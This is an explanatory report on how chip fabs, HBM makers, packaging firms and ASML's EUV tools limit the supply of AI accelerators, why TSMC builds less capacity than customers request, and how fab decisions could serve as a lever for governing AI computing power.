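# Chip fabrication capacity and the supply of AI accelerators: how fabs decide what to build, and proposals to govern AI computing power through them

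## How an AI accelerator is made and who decides how many

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the arithmetic of AI models. The best-known examples are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Large data centres hold tens of thousands of accelerators, which AI companies need to train models and run them for users. Neither Nvidia nor Google manufactures its own. A few companies, most of them in East Asia, make the chips in factories called fabs, and they commit money to a new fab years before it produces its first chip. The supply of accelerators in 2030 therefore depends partly on what those companies decide in 2026. Governments already try to influence such decisions, and some proposals would go further and use the fabs to control the growth of AI.

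### From silicon wafer to finished accelerator

Chipmaking begins with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon about 30 centimetres across in a modern fab. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines etch the pattern into the surface or lay new material on top. These steps repeat layer by layer, dozens of times over several months. The finished wafer carries a grid of identical chips, which a saw cuts apart into dies. Some dies have defects, and the share that work is called the yield. Larger dies are more likely to have a defect, and accelerator dies are among the largest in production.

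The processor dies come from a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. The dominant foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Each generation of its manufacturing process is called a node and has a name such as N3 ("3-nanometre") or N2. The number labels the generation and does not give the physical size of every feature (Market Business News, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*). A newer node fits more transistors into the same area, so each wafer yields more computing power. In 2026 most accelerator designs have converged on N3. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, lists Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium3 among them.

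A fab needs extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography tools to make chips at 5 nanometres or below, according to the OECD's *The chip landscape*. These tools print the finest layers of a chip.

A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly, so an accelerator has high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor. HBM is made from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of a computer. The manufacturer stacks eight, twelve or more DRAM dies on a base die, which connects the stack to the processor. The Korean technology reporter 박 (2026) writes in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* that Samsung makes the base die for HBM4, the newest generation, on its own 4-nanometre logic process. Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM takes roughly three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, and that HBM4 could raise the ratio to nearly four.

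Advanced packaging joins these parts in one unit. TSMC's main version, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), places the processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a layer of very fine wiring, and mounts the assembly on a substrate that connects it to the circuit board. Yield matters even more here than on the wafer, because a failed package can waste good processors and expensive memory. 周 (2026), in *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*, reports a yield above 98% for a large CoWoS format now in volume production, and a TSMC plan for a 2028 version that holds up to 20 HBM stacks. The packaging firms ASE and Amkor have also taken on CoWoS work, and Intel sells a rival method, EMIB.

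Manufacturers cannot ship an accelerator that lacks any of these parts. The binding constraint is the input whose shortage limits total output, and more of any other input does not raise output until that shortage eases. The binding constraint has changed more than once since 2022.

### The companies that decide

Market shares by revenue show how few companies control each step. The foundry shares below come from the research firm TrendForce, as reported in The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The memory shares come from another research firm, Counterpoint. The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) reports those for DRAM, and 박 reports those for HBM. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, as International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026)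 notes.

| Product | Companies and shares | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry work, all nodes | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% | Q2 2026 | The Tribune |
| DRAM, including HBM | Samsung 38%, SK Hynix 29%, Micron 21%, CXMT 9% | Q3 2026 | The Korea Times |
| HBM alone | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% (rounded) | Q2 2026 | 박 |
| EUV tools | ASML, sole maker | 2026 | International Business Times |

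The foundry row understates TSMC's position in accelerators because it counts cheap chips on old nodes as well as advanced ones. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026) credits TSMC with more than 90% of the advanced logic chips in AI servers. TechSoda gives no source, but the figure is consistent with the list of designs on N3. SMIC and CXMT are Chinese, and their place in the table matters for later arguments about denying China the means to make chips.

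In the second quarter of 2025, SK Hynix had 64% of the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and Samsung had 15%. A year later, the gap between them had shrunk from 49 percentage points to 17, but these two companies and Micron still supplied practically all HBM.

ASML makes a small number of EUV systems each year, and they have to meet demand from every advanced maker of logic and memory chips in the world. It sold 17 in the third quarter of 2026 for €4.1 billion, or roughly €240 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at around 65 standard EUV systems. It plans to add 30% for 2027, which would make about 85, and is looking into a further 30% for 2028.

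Nvidia, Google and the big cloud companies are not in the table because they own no fabs of this kind. They have influence because they place the orders and sometimes pay in advance, but a fab's owner decides whether to spend money on it.

### Four decisions behind the word "capacity"

A fab's capacity is the number of wafers it can process in a month with its installed tools. Wafer starts are the wafers that enter the line, and utilisation is starts divided by capacity. Output can therefore rise considerably without any increase in capacity. The analyst Lu Hsing-chih, in 聯合新聞網's *純晶圓代工 台積電連連稱霸！連續兩季拿下73%市占率* (2026), estimates that TSMC raised its utilisation by 12 points to 96% in 2026 and would reach 100% by the end of the year. TSMC cannot repeat that gain in 2027. Chiam and colleagues expected utilisation for N3 alone to exceed 100% in the second half of 2026. This is possible because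 capacity is a nominal figure, which TSMC can exceed by running its lines harder and sending some layers to other fabs for processing.

News reports and policy papers often use "capacity" to refer to four separate decisions, which take different lengths of time and are not all made by the same people.

The slowest decision is whether to build a new fab. The fab's owner makes it, usually after long talks with customers. SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry site, quotes C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, as saying that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up to full volume. TechSoda reports his estimate for the ramp as two to three years, which makes the full range three to six years from decision to full output. A new node takes longer. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that A14, the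 node after N2, takes five to seven years in total, including development of the technology. TSMC plans 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years and five or six more abroad, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026).

Customers waiting for new memory fabs have been paying far more for hardly any more memory. In the third quarter of 2026, DRAM makers earned nearly five times as much revenue as a year earlier, while the number of bits they shipped grew by only about 4%, according to Counterpoint's figures in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026). Counterpoint does not expect the main new memory fabs to start production until 2028.

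Once a company has finished a cleanroom, a hall with almost no dust in the air, it can fill it with tools at once, in stages, or not at all. Tools can't be installed without this space, which is why Chiam and colleagues name it as the limit on N3 for the next two years. At TSMC's second Arizona fab, the building was complete and tools were going in by mid-October 2026, and 张 reports a production start in the third quarter of 2027, about a year later. Fab owners have to order tools much earlier. Some customers of the toolmaker ASML are already asking about deliveries in 2029 and 2030, so when a fab owner can install new tools depends partly on ASML's own expansion plans.

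The cost of tools also explains much of the caution in these first two decisions. A company spreads that cost over several years as depreciation, and bears the charge even when the tools stand idle. An empty fab is therefore ruinous, while an old one that still has customers is very profitable because its tools are already depreciated. TSMC's 3-nanometre process went into production in 2022, and an analyst cited by TechSoda expects its equipment to be fully depreciated by 2027. TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said that gross margins are generally very high once equipment is fully depreciated.

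Once the lines are running, TSMC's management negotiates with customers over how to divide the wafers among them. Wei told analysts in July that central processors (CPUs), GPUs and custom accelerators all use the same leading-edge technologies, and that TSMC works with its customers to balance the supply among them. Chiam and colleagues call the company a "kingmaker". In their model, AI products take just under 60% of N3 wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027, mostly at the expense of phones and personal computers, though some phone makers had planned to move to N2 anyway. They estimate that if TSMC moved a quarter of 2026's smartphone wafers on N3, about 109,000, to accelerators, it could make around 0.7 million more Rubin GPUs (six or seven per wafer) or 1.5 million more TPU v7s, though the extra chips would still need memory and packaging.

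Such a shift requires no construction, but it takes at least the months that a wafer spends in the line, and the new customer must already have a design for that node. Contracts may also limit it. In a long-term agreement, a customer commits to volumes, and sometimes prepays, before the capacity exists. KB Securities estimates that Samsung has sold almost 80% of its 2027 memory output, much of it in five-year contracts, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (2026). Changing foundry altogether takes longer, about five years by Wei's estimate. He has an interest in discouraging customers from leaving, but the redesign and testing do take substantial work.

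The remaining decision is which product a line makes. The options are limited, because a memory fab cannot switch to GPUs just by changing its schedule. Of the 48 fabs in the OECD database that can make advanced logic (a broad class, below 20 nanometres), 96% make nothing else, and of the 79 that can make DRAM or flash storage, more than 88% make nothing else.

Within each family, manufacturers can shift production from one product to another. Memory firms make HBM and ordinary DRAM from the same wafer supply and set the mix by comparing what each product earns. Engadget cites a Samsung executive who expected HBM to go from 20% of DRAM production in 2026 to nearly 30% in 2027, so the mix can shift by about ten percentage points in a year. HBM needs much more wafer per bit, so each shift towards HBM reduces the total amount of memory produced. TSMC is making a similar shift between nodes.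 It is converting 5-nanometre tools in Taiwan to 3-nanometre work and winding down two old fabs to free their floor space for advanced chips. How long a change of product takes depends on how many tools the owner must replace or retune, and then on how fast the yield recovers.

### Compute and its governance

In AI policy, "compute" is short for computing power. The compute stock is the computing power already installed, and the compute flow is what each year's new chips add to it. Decisions about fabs affect the flow. Suppose the stock is 100 units and fabs produce 50 more each year. If every fab owner stopped expanding capacity, the stock would still reach 150 after one year and 200 after two, minus whatever wears out.

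Compute governance means influencing AI development by controlling computing hardware or using information about it. Hardware is easier to control than software, which anyone can copy, because advanced chips come from only a few dozen very expensive fabrication plants (fabs), and the most advanced chips require machines that only one company sells. A government could pay for domestic fabs or deny a rival the tools to build them. A group of governments could agree on a production cap, which limits how many AI chips, or how much computing power, firms may make in a given period. They could also require a different kind of chip.

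Because so few firms decide how many accelerators are made, their decisions may already govern AI. That would be true if TSMC's or Samsung's guess about future demand set how much computing power anyone could have, whatever AI companies and governments preferred. Whether anyone could govern AI deliberately through these firms is a separate question. A bottleneck can limit everyone without giving anyone control over it, and this one involves companies in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and the Netherlands, which answer to different governments and to their own shareholders.

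A policy's speed and effect also depend on which of the four decisions a government tries to change. A subsidy or ban that altered a building plan in 2027 would have its full effect on output between 2030 and 2033. A rule about which customers TSMC may serve could change who gets accelerators within about a year, without changing the number of wafers produced.

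## Which input limits supply: logic wafers, packaging, memory, lithography tools or power

An accelerator needs processor dies, memory stacks and a package that joins them. The number of accelerators the industry can make in a year is therefore the smallest of three quantities:

- logic wafers × good dies per wafer ÷ dies per accelerator
- packaging wafers × good packages per wafer
- HBM stacks ÷ stacks per accelerator

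In an example with invented numbers, a foundry makes 100,000 logic wafers with 60 good dies on each. Each accelerator uses two dies, so there are enough for 3.0 million accelerators. Packaging firms process 150,000 wafers and get 16 good packages from each, enough for 2.4 million. Memory makers supply 16 million HBM stacks, and each accelerator takes eight, enough for 2.0 million. Memory therefore limits output to 2.0 million accelerators, even if the foundry doubles its production of logic wafers.

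With 20% more memory stacks, output rises to 2.4 million accelerators, at which point packaging becomes the limit. To use all the logic dies, the industry would need both 50% more stacks and 25% more packaging capacity.

Chip designers can also change which input limits supply without anyone building or closing a fab. If the next accelerator carries 12 stacks instead of eight, the same 16 million stacks supply only 1.33 million units, though each unit may be much more powerful. Chiam and colleagues report that Nvidia raised HBM capacity per GPU by 50% from Blackwell to its successors, Blackwell Ultra and Rubin, and they expect another roughly fourfold increase with Rubin Ultra.

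Logic fabs and the newest DRAM fabs both need EUV lithography tools, so a shortage of tools slows the growth of both logic wafer and memory supply. Electricity limits how many finished accelerators can run. If each of the 2.0 million accelerators drew 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server around it, together they would need 4 gigawatts. If data centres could supply only 3 gigawatts, half a million accelerators could not run.

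### From packaging to wafers and memory

Packaging was the first serious shortage after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 set off the boom in AI spending. Complaints about electricity and data-centre space followed, and by March 2026 SemiAnalysis was describing a shortage of the chips themselves, both advanced logic and memory.

The firm's founder, Dylan Patel, explained this order by how each supply chain grew. In a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that packaging, power and data centres had to expand almost from nothing but are much simpler to build than a fab. Fabs take longer to build, but AI companies could at first take over capacity that phone and PC makers had been using instead of waiting for new fabs, which postponed the shortage of wafers.

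Patel thinks this reserve has run out. But in his own firm's model, phones and other non-AI products still use a large minority of N3 wafers in 2026, and AI displaces most of them only in 2027.

GPUs account for only part of AI's demand for N3. Nvidia's Vera CPU, which sits beside the Rubin GPUs in a rack, is also made on N3, as are the switches that connect the GPUs and some of the chips that drive the optical links. A foundry that makes more GPU dies without these other chips can't supply a complete rack.

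The estimates come from SemiAnalysis's three models, which cover foundries, accelerators and memory. Patel says the firm tracks every fab, tool and data centre, and it sells the results. Outsiders can't easily check the inputs, and TSMC publishes only broad figures, such as AI accelerators' share of its revenue, so the percentages are best read as one firm's informed estimates. The claim of a shortage at N3 has better support, because TSMC's management also describes its capacity as very tight.

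Packaging is still scarce, but Chiam and colleagues no longer consider it the main limit on supply. TSMC plans its CoWoS packaging capacity around the N3 wafers it expects to have, since any packaging lines beyond that would sit idle. Customers can also get packaging from other companies. Nvidia turned to Amkor to package H200 GPUs for China, and Amazon and Google have adopted Intel's EMIB packaging to different degrees.

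It is harder to say whether N3 wafers or memory will limit supply more in 2026. Chiam and colleagues rank N3 as the tighter limit, with memory close behind. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin systems takes about 55,000 N3 wafers and 170,000 DRAM wafers. The 109,000 smartphone wafers that TSMC might move to accelerators would be enough for about 2 gigawatts, but memory makers would then have to find about 340,000 DRAM wafers to match.

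Falling sales of phones and PCs would free only some of the wafers needed to make HBM. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% drop in consumer shipments would free about 7% of all DRAM bits, equal to nearly 80% of 2026 demand for HBM. But HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit, so the freed wafers would make only about a quarter of the HBM that the industry needs. Even that is optimistic, because the firm expects consumer shipments to fall by only 10–15% and thinks memory makers have already planned for it.

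Accelerator designers could in principle use ordinary DRAM instead of HBM and get far more bits from each wafer, but its bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor, is much lower. Patel estimates that one HBM4 stack, with 2,048 connections each carrying about 10 billion bits a second, provides about 2.5 terabytes a second. Ordinary DDR5 memory attached along the same length of chip edge provides 64 to 128 gigabytes a second, about 20 to 40 times less. The processor would be idle most of the time because data would arrive too slowly. Patel accepts that a slower and cheaper service is possible, but doubts that many customers want one.

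Prices don't reliably show which input is scarcer. Memory prices rose steeply in 2026, as one would expect if memory were the binding constraint, but TSMC chooses not to charge whatever the market will bear. On TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, described its pricing as "strategic, not opportunistic". A memory shortage therefore mostly raises prices, while a shortage of N3 wafers mostly leaves customers unable to buy more. According to Patel, Google, for example, asked TSMC for more wafers after demand for its Gemini models jumped in late 2025, and TSMC could offer perhaps 5–10% more for 2026.

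A lack of finished cleanroom space is the immediate cause of both shortages, and Patel expects it to be the main limit in 2026 and 2027.

### Will EUV tools set a ceiling of 200 gigawatts a year?

Patel argues that EUV tools will become the bottleneck by 2028 or 2029. He calculates that by 2030 the world's EUV tools could make enough chips each year for new AI servers that draw about 200 gigawatts of electricity.

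In this calculation, 1 gigawatt of Rubin systems needs 55,000 wafers on N3, 6,000 on a 5-nanometre process and 170,000 of DRAM. Each N3 wafer goes through an EUV tool about 20 times, once for each of its finest layers, so the N3 wafers need 1.1 million passes. Patel puts the total for all the wafers at about 2 million, which leaves an average of around five passes for each of the others.

Patel then assumes that an EUV tool processes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it completes about 590,000 passes a year. The two million passes needed for a gigawatt therefore take 3.4 tools, which he rounds to 3.5. Chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV tools in early 2026. Patel expects ASML to make about 70 more in 2026, 80 in 2027 and 100 a year by 2030, which would bring the total to about 700. At 3.5 tools per gigawatt, 700 tools could support 200 gigawatts.

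This would still allow very fast growth. Patel estimates that the United States is adding about 20 gigawatts in 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would use about a quarter of the 200 gigawatts.

ASML's output is the easiest of these assumptions to test. Patel doubted that ASML could make many more than 100 tools a year by 2030, even if it expanded aggressively, because its suppliers are so specialised. Each tool needs about 18 extremely precise mirrors and lenses, mostly from the German company Zeiss, where Patel guessed that fewer than a thousand people do this work. The light source is made in San Diego, and another main component comes from Connecticut.

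ASML has since announced faster growth than Patel expected. It shipped 44 standard EUV tools in 2025, and Tom's Hardware calculates that it would make about 110 in 2028 if both of its planned increases go ahead. That is more than Patel expected for 2030. ASML told analysts in July that it could make both increases in its existing buildings, according to a machine-translated summary in StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). By October it was looking for ways to increase production further in 2028, according to dpa-AFX's *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook* (2026).

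Yet the extra tools would barely raise the ceiling. If ASML made 65, 85 and 110 tools in 2026, 2027 and 2028 and then stayed at 110 a year, chipmakers would have 730 to 780 by the end of 2030, 4–11% more than Patel's 700. Some of the last machines would also arrive too late to add to output that year, because ASML takes each one apart for shipping and needs months to reassemble and test it at the fab.

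The speed of each tool matters far more. In a video on its first-quarter results, ASML (2026) rated its current model at 230 wafers an hour, three times Patel's figure. It rates the next model at 260 and expects to reach 330 by 2031 with a more powerful light source. Patel said he left out future improvements to simplify the arithmetic, but that doesn't explain his low starting figure. Older machines are slower, and a fab may expose each layer for longer than ASML assumes in its ratings, but it is unclear whether this accounts for a threefold difference.

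Chipmakers are also upgrading the tools they already own, which increases output without new tools or more cleanroom space. In a second video, ASML (2026) said that its service and upgrade business brought in €300 million more than expected in the second quarter because customers wanted more productive machines.

Patel also assumes, as he admits, that every EUV tool makes AI chips, though phones, PCs and ordinary servers need advanced chips too. He puts current AI additions at 20 to 30 gigawatts a year. At 3.5 tools per gigawatt, they would need 70 to 105 tools, or roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the total in early 2026. The comparison is rough because many of the accelerators going into data centres in 2026 are older designs that need different wafers, but it shows how much other production AI would have to displace to reach 200 gigawatts.

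Changing one assumption at a time, and keeping the rest of Patel's arithmetic, gives very different ceilings for 2030:

| Assumption | Tools making AI chips | Tools per gigawatt | Gigawatts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's original figures | 700 | 3.5 | 200 |
| ASML reaches 110 tools a year in 2028 and stays there | 730–780 | 3.5 | 209–223 |
| Half of all tools make AI chips | 350 | 3.5 | 100 |
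| Tools average 115 wafers an hour | 700 | 2.3 | about 310 |
| Tools average 230 wafers an hour, ASML's current rating | 700 | 1.1 | about 610 |

The number of passes per gigawatt could change as well. StatementDog's summary attributes part of ASML's sales growth among memory makers to newer generations of DRAM, which use more EUV layers and would therefore lower the ceiling. But memory makers hope to build DRAM cells in vertical layers by the end of the decade or soon after, and Patel thinks this "3D DRAM" would greatly increase the number of bits from each EUV pass.

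Fabs could also get round the ceiling by making accelerators on older processes. They can make 7-nanometre chips with deep-ultraviolet (DUV) tools, which are more plentiful than EUV tools. Dwarkesh Patel suggested in the interview that these fabs might add another 50 or 100 gigawatts. Dylan Patel replied that this could happen if demand became desperate enough, but that the chips would be much worse than their raw arithmetic speed suggests. Large models run across many chips at once, and data moves far more slowly between chips than within one. Weaker chips force the operator to split the model into more pieces. He said, for example, that Blackwell runs some models about 20 times faster than the older Hopper GPU at a given response speed, although its arithmetic is only two or three times as fast. Both are on the same generation of process, so the example is better evidence of the value of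 good system design than of the performance lost by using an old node. Designers could carry some of those improvements back to 7 nanometres, though Dylan Patel thinks others would be impossible there.

Gigawatts are also an awkward unit for a limit on computing power, because the work chips do per watt varies. AI chips draw roughly 1 watt per square millimetre. Patel says that doubling this might raise performance by only 20%, though the same wafers would then account for twice as many gigawatts. A more efficient chip could do more work on the same electricity.

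EUV tools could plausibly limit AI late in the decade, but the figure of 200 gigawatts is much less certain than it looks. ASML warned in October that it will not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028, which supports the claim about tools and suggests they may run short earlier than Patel expected. The warning doesn't show that tools will be the binding constraint on accelerators in those years, because chipmakers that want more tools than ASML can deliver may also be waiting for buildings to put them in.

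### Chips against power and money

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the company's January call that cloud companies had told him its silicon was the bottleneck. An analyst had asked whether he took the supply of electricity for data centres into account. Wei said he had put the question to the cloud companies, which replied that they had started planning their power five or six years earlier and that he should solve the silicon problem first. He had also looked into the supply of turbines, server racks and cooling systems and found no problem so far.

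The cloud companies know their own construction plans best, but they wanted TSMC to build more, so they had a reason to say this and not to mention that they might lack the power to run the chips. Wei's own checks are stronger evidence, though he gave few details.

Google's position is stronger evidence. Patel says Google can't get enough of its own TPUs made to fill its data centres, so it has to install many Nvidia GPUs, although TPUs would suit it better. If that is right, Google has buildings and power ready before it has the chips to use them.

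High rental prices are weaker evidence of a chip shortage. Patel has seen AI companies agree to pay as much as $2.40 an hour for an H100, an Nvidia GPU from the Hopper generation, against a cost of about $1.40. But the rental price covers a building and electricity as well as the chip, so it would rise in much the same way if there were plenty of new chips and nowhere to run them.

Patel argues that power can keep up because developers have many ways to generate it. Only three companies make the large, efficient gas turbines that data-centre developers would prefer, but he counts 16 manufacturers of gas-powered generating equipment. Developers can also use ship engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. Some of these options cost more than twice as much per kilowatt as an efficient gas plant, but that matters little because electricity is a small part of the total cost of running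 an AI chip. Patel estimates that doubling the price of power would raise the cost of running an H100 from $1.40 to about $1.50 an hour.

Building times also support his view. Companies can build a data centre in less than a year, and Amazon has done it in eight months, while a fab takes two to three years. A shortage of data-centre space can therefore be fixed sooner than a shortage of fab capacity.

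Power and construction are still difficult. Patel himself says that delays at data centres have kept several cloud providers from delivering all the computing power they promised, and he calls labour a "humongous constraint". One 1.2-gigawatt site in Texas had about 5,000 workers at its peak. At that rate, building 100 gigawatts at once would take more than 400,000 workers, and the United States has about 800,000 electricians. Patel expects developers to reduce the work on site by having factories in Asia assemble whole sections of a data centre. This would probably help, but it would have to happen on a very large scale. Permits and grid connections also differ from place to place, so a lack of power can stop one project while another has power but not enough chips to fill its racks.

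The second half of 2026 brought more signs of scarce chips. DRAM makers' revenue jumped, and ASML's chief executive said in October that leading chipmakers expected demand for their products to exceed supply through at least 2028. He attributed their confidence to long-term commitments from their own customers. Those customers would probably hold back if large numbers of accelerators were standing idle for lack of power. This evidence is indirect, because companies that fear a shortage may order early, and commitments for 2028 depend on unfinished data centres.

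Money has limited individual companies. Patel says that for about four months cloud providers refused to sign new deals with OpenAI because they doubted it could pay, and that they changed their minds after it raised more money. Anthropic deliberately bought less computing power than it might have, because it feared bankruptcy if its revenue grew more slowly than expected. When its revenue grew quickly, it had to look for capacity at short notice. Neither case shows that the industry as a whole is short of money. Wei said he had checked the finances of the big cloud companies before raising TSMC's spending, and found them "very rich".

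Buyers' wealth would be a much tighter limit at the scale of Patel's EUV ceiling. He puts the cost of a 1-gigawatt data centre, including its chips, at about $50 billion. At that price, the 200 gigawatts a year that all the EUV tools could supply would cost $10 trillion, about ten times what he estimates the whole supply chain is spending in 2026. Even the 100 gigawatts that half the tools could supply would cost $5 trillion. Prices might fall, especially if Nvidia and the memory makers accepted lower margins. But unless AI revenue grows enormously, buyers will run out of money well before they can order enough chips to occupy every EUV tool in the world.

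## Why a foundry builds less capacity than its customers ask for

An analyst on TSMC's January 2026 call said the company had been unable to meet demand from its AI customers since 2024. It was still short of wafers later in 2026, when it broke ground on its fifth fab in Arizona and Wei joked to customers that he had no more to share. Lisa Su, head of the chip designer AMD, came on stage a few minutes later and asked for more anyway, according to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*. Hock Tan, head of the chip designer Broadcom, recalled once asking Wei for wafers as a friend. Wei replied that Apple, AMD and Nvidia were his friends too, and asked what they would do if he gave the wafers to Broadcom, as 聯合新聞網's *科技CEO三天王向台積要產能 凸顯AI訂單需求強勁* reports.

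TSMC could have paid for more fabs. In 2025 its operations brought in about $32 billion more than it spent on buildings and tools, and by the end of September 2026 it held about $126 billion in cash and securities. Its managers may have built no more than they did because they doubted the demand, because scarcity benefits a dominant supplier, or because nobody could have built much faster. A government or customer that wanted more chips would need a different remedy in each case.

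### Costs that continue when orders stop

When orders fall, a foundry can buy less silicon and fewer chemicals, but it still bears the cost of its buildings and tools. A €240 million EUV tool that loses its value over five years costs €48 million a year, or about €130,000 a day, whether or not it prints wafers. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* (January 2026) that this makes a foundry riskier than almost any other kind of business.

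A new manufacturing process also earns least at the start. TSMC began making 3-nanometre chips in 2022, and Huang expected their gross margin to reach the company's average only in 2026. In July he expected the launch of N2 to lower the company's overall margin by three to four percentage points in the second half of the year. According to Huang, building capacity for a given number of wafers a month takes substantially more capital for N2 than for N3, and will take more still for A14. A slump soon after a new fab opened would therefore leave TSMC with idle tools that had earned back very little of their cost.

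Wei has to decide how much to build years before the new capacity is available. He said in January that TSMC's spending in 2026 would add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027, so he was planning for 2028 and 2029. By July he expected very strong demand until 2029 or 2030, but he wasn't sure whether it would dip before then. Even a short dip could be expensive if several fabs opened during it.

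### TSMC's spending since 2021

TSMC spent $167 billion on buildings and tools from 2021 to 2025. It spent about $66 billion of that in 2021 and 2022, an average of $33 billion a year. Spending dropped to about $30 billion in 2023 and $29.8 billion in 2024, then rose to $40.9 billion in 2025.

In January, Huang announced a 2026 budget of $52–56 billion. TSMC said in April that it would spend near the top of that range, raised the budget to $60–64 billion in July and left it there in October. Over the same months, it raised its revenue growth forecast from close to 30% to 44%, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports. The revenue figures below are approximations based on these growth rates.

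| Year | Capital spending | Revenue | Spending as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $29.8 billion | about $90 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $40.9 billion | $122 billion | 34% |
| 2026, as planned in January | $52–56 billion | about $158 billion | 33–35% |
| 2026, as expected in October | $60–64 billion | about $176 billion | 34–36% |

TSMC's spending in dollars has doubled in two years but has hardly changed as a share of revenue, so the company has mostly expanded in step with its sales. Wei attributed the July increase to growing demand, with customers pressing him for more, and to higher tool prices, so part of the increase bought no extra capacity.

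Analysts expect TSMC's spending to rise again in 2027. The average forecast is $75 billion, while Goldman Sachs expects $85 billion and UBS expects $90 billion, according to 张. TSMC has said only that it will spend significantly more from 2026 to 2028 than the $101 billion it spent in the previous three years.

### Thompson's "TSMC brake"

Thompson wrote his article soon after the January call. He thinks that TSMC's caution has acted as a brake on the whole AI industry, and his argument runs as follows:

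1. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the big cloud companies sharply increased their capital spending. TSMC's was roughly flat, and fell in both 2023 and 2024.
2. A fab takes two to three years to build, so the low spending of those years caused today's shortage.
3. TSMC is behaving rationally, because unused fabs would bring it huge losses and weaken its prices for years.
4. The risk doesn't go away when TSMC avoids it. If demand turns out to be high, the cloud companies lose the revenue they would have earned with the missing chips.
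5. Customers can't fix this by asking TSMC to build more, since that amounts to asking it to take the risk back. TSMC will invest more only if it fears losing business to another foundry.

He concludes that the cloud companies and chip designers should do what it takes to make Samsung or Intel a real alternative. He expects this would cost them less than the revenue they stand to lose by the end of the decade. He thinks they have been slow to see this because no cloud company goes bankrupt for lack of chips, and lost revenue doesn't appear in a company's accounts.

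TSMC's figures support what Thompson says about its spending, but AI was not yet most of its business in those years. Even in 2025, AI accelerators brought in less than a fifth of TSMC's revenue, and Wei said its other markets had only just passed their low point. Anyone planning for total demand in 2023 had good reason to limit spending. TSMC also had spare capacity in 2025, about a sixth of its total if utilisation rose by 12 points to 96% in 2026, as Lu Hsing-chih estimates. Most of that spare capacity was presumably on older nodes.

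TSMC's caution slowed the growth of its advanced capacity, but capacity still grew while spending was flat, because the company was buying about $30 billion of buildings and tools every year. An analyst on TSMC's July call quoted a company chart that shows combined N3 and N5 capacity growing by about 25% a year from 2022 to 2027, which would triple it.

### A model of the choice

A simple model with invented numbers can test whether building less than customers ask for is rational, and for whom. A foundry has to decide today how much capacity to build. In three years, demand is equally likely to be 100 units or 160. Each unit sells for 100. Each unit of capacity costs 35, which the foundry pays in advance and can't recover. There are no other costs.

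If the foundry builds capacity for 100 units, it sells them all whether demand is high or low and earns 100 × (100 − 35) = 6,500. If it builds for 160 and demand is high, it earns 160 × 65 = 10,400. If demand is low, it sells only 100 units but has paid for 160, so it earns 10,000 − 5,600 = 4,400. At equal odds, the larger fab earns an average of 7,400, so the foundry should build it. An extra unit of capacity costs 35 and brings in 100 if it sells, so expansion raises expected profit whenever the chance of high demand is above 35%.

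This assumes that customers keep paying 100 when a third of the fab stands idle. In practice they would bargain. If the price falls to 70 in a glut, the foundry earns only 7,000 − 5,600 = 1,400 when demand is low. Its average profit drops to 5,900, less than the safe 6,500 it would earn by building less. If high and low demand are equally likely, building less is the better choice whenever the price in a glut falls below 82.

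| Capacity and price | Profit if demand is 100 | Profit if demand is 160 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds 100 | 6,500 | 6,500 | 6,500 |
| Builds 160, price stays at 100 | 4,400 | 10,400 | 7,400 |
| Builds 160, price falls to 70 in a glut | 1,400 | 10,400 | 5,900 |
| Builds 100, a rival builds 60 | 875 | 6,500 | about 3,690 |

These numbers are fairly close to TSMC's. Its gross margin is 66%, so production costs are about a third of revenue, though some of those costs would stop if the production lines stopped. On the July call, another analyst guessed that demand for the most advanced chips was 30% to 50% above what TSMC could supply. Wei would not give a figure, but he called the gap "very big".

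With the fall in price, the foundry needs a 57% chance of high demand before it will build 160. The threshold rises from 35% because a glut costs the foundry 30 on each of the 100 units it would have sold anyway. A small foundry could ignore that loss, since its extra wafers would barely affect the market price. If both firms thought high demand had a 50% chance, the small one would expand, but the dominant one would not because of its market power, even though it had never raised a price.

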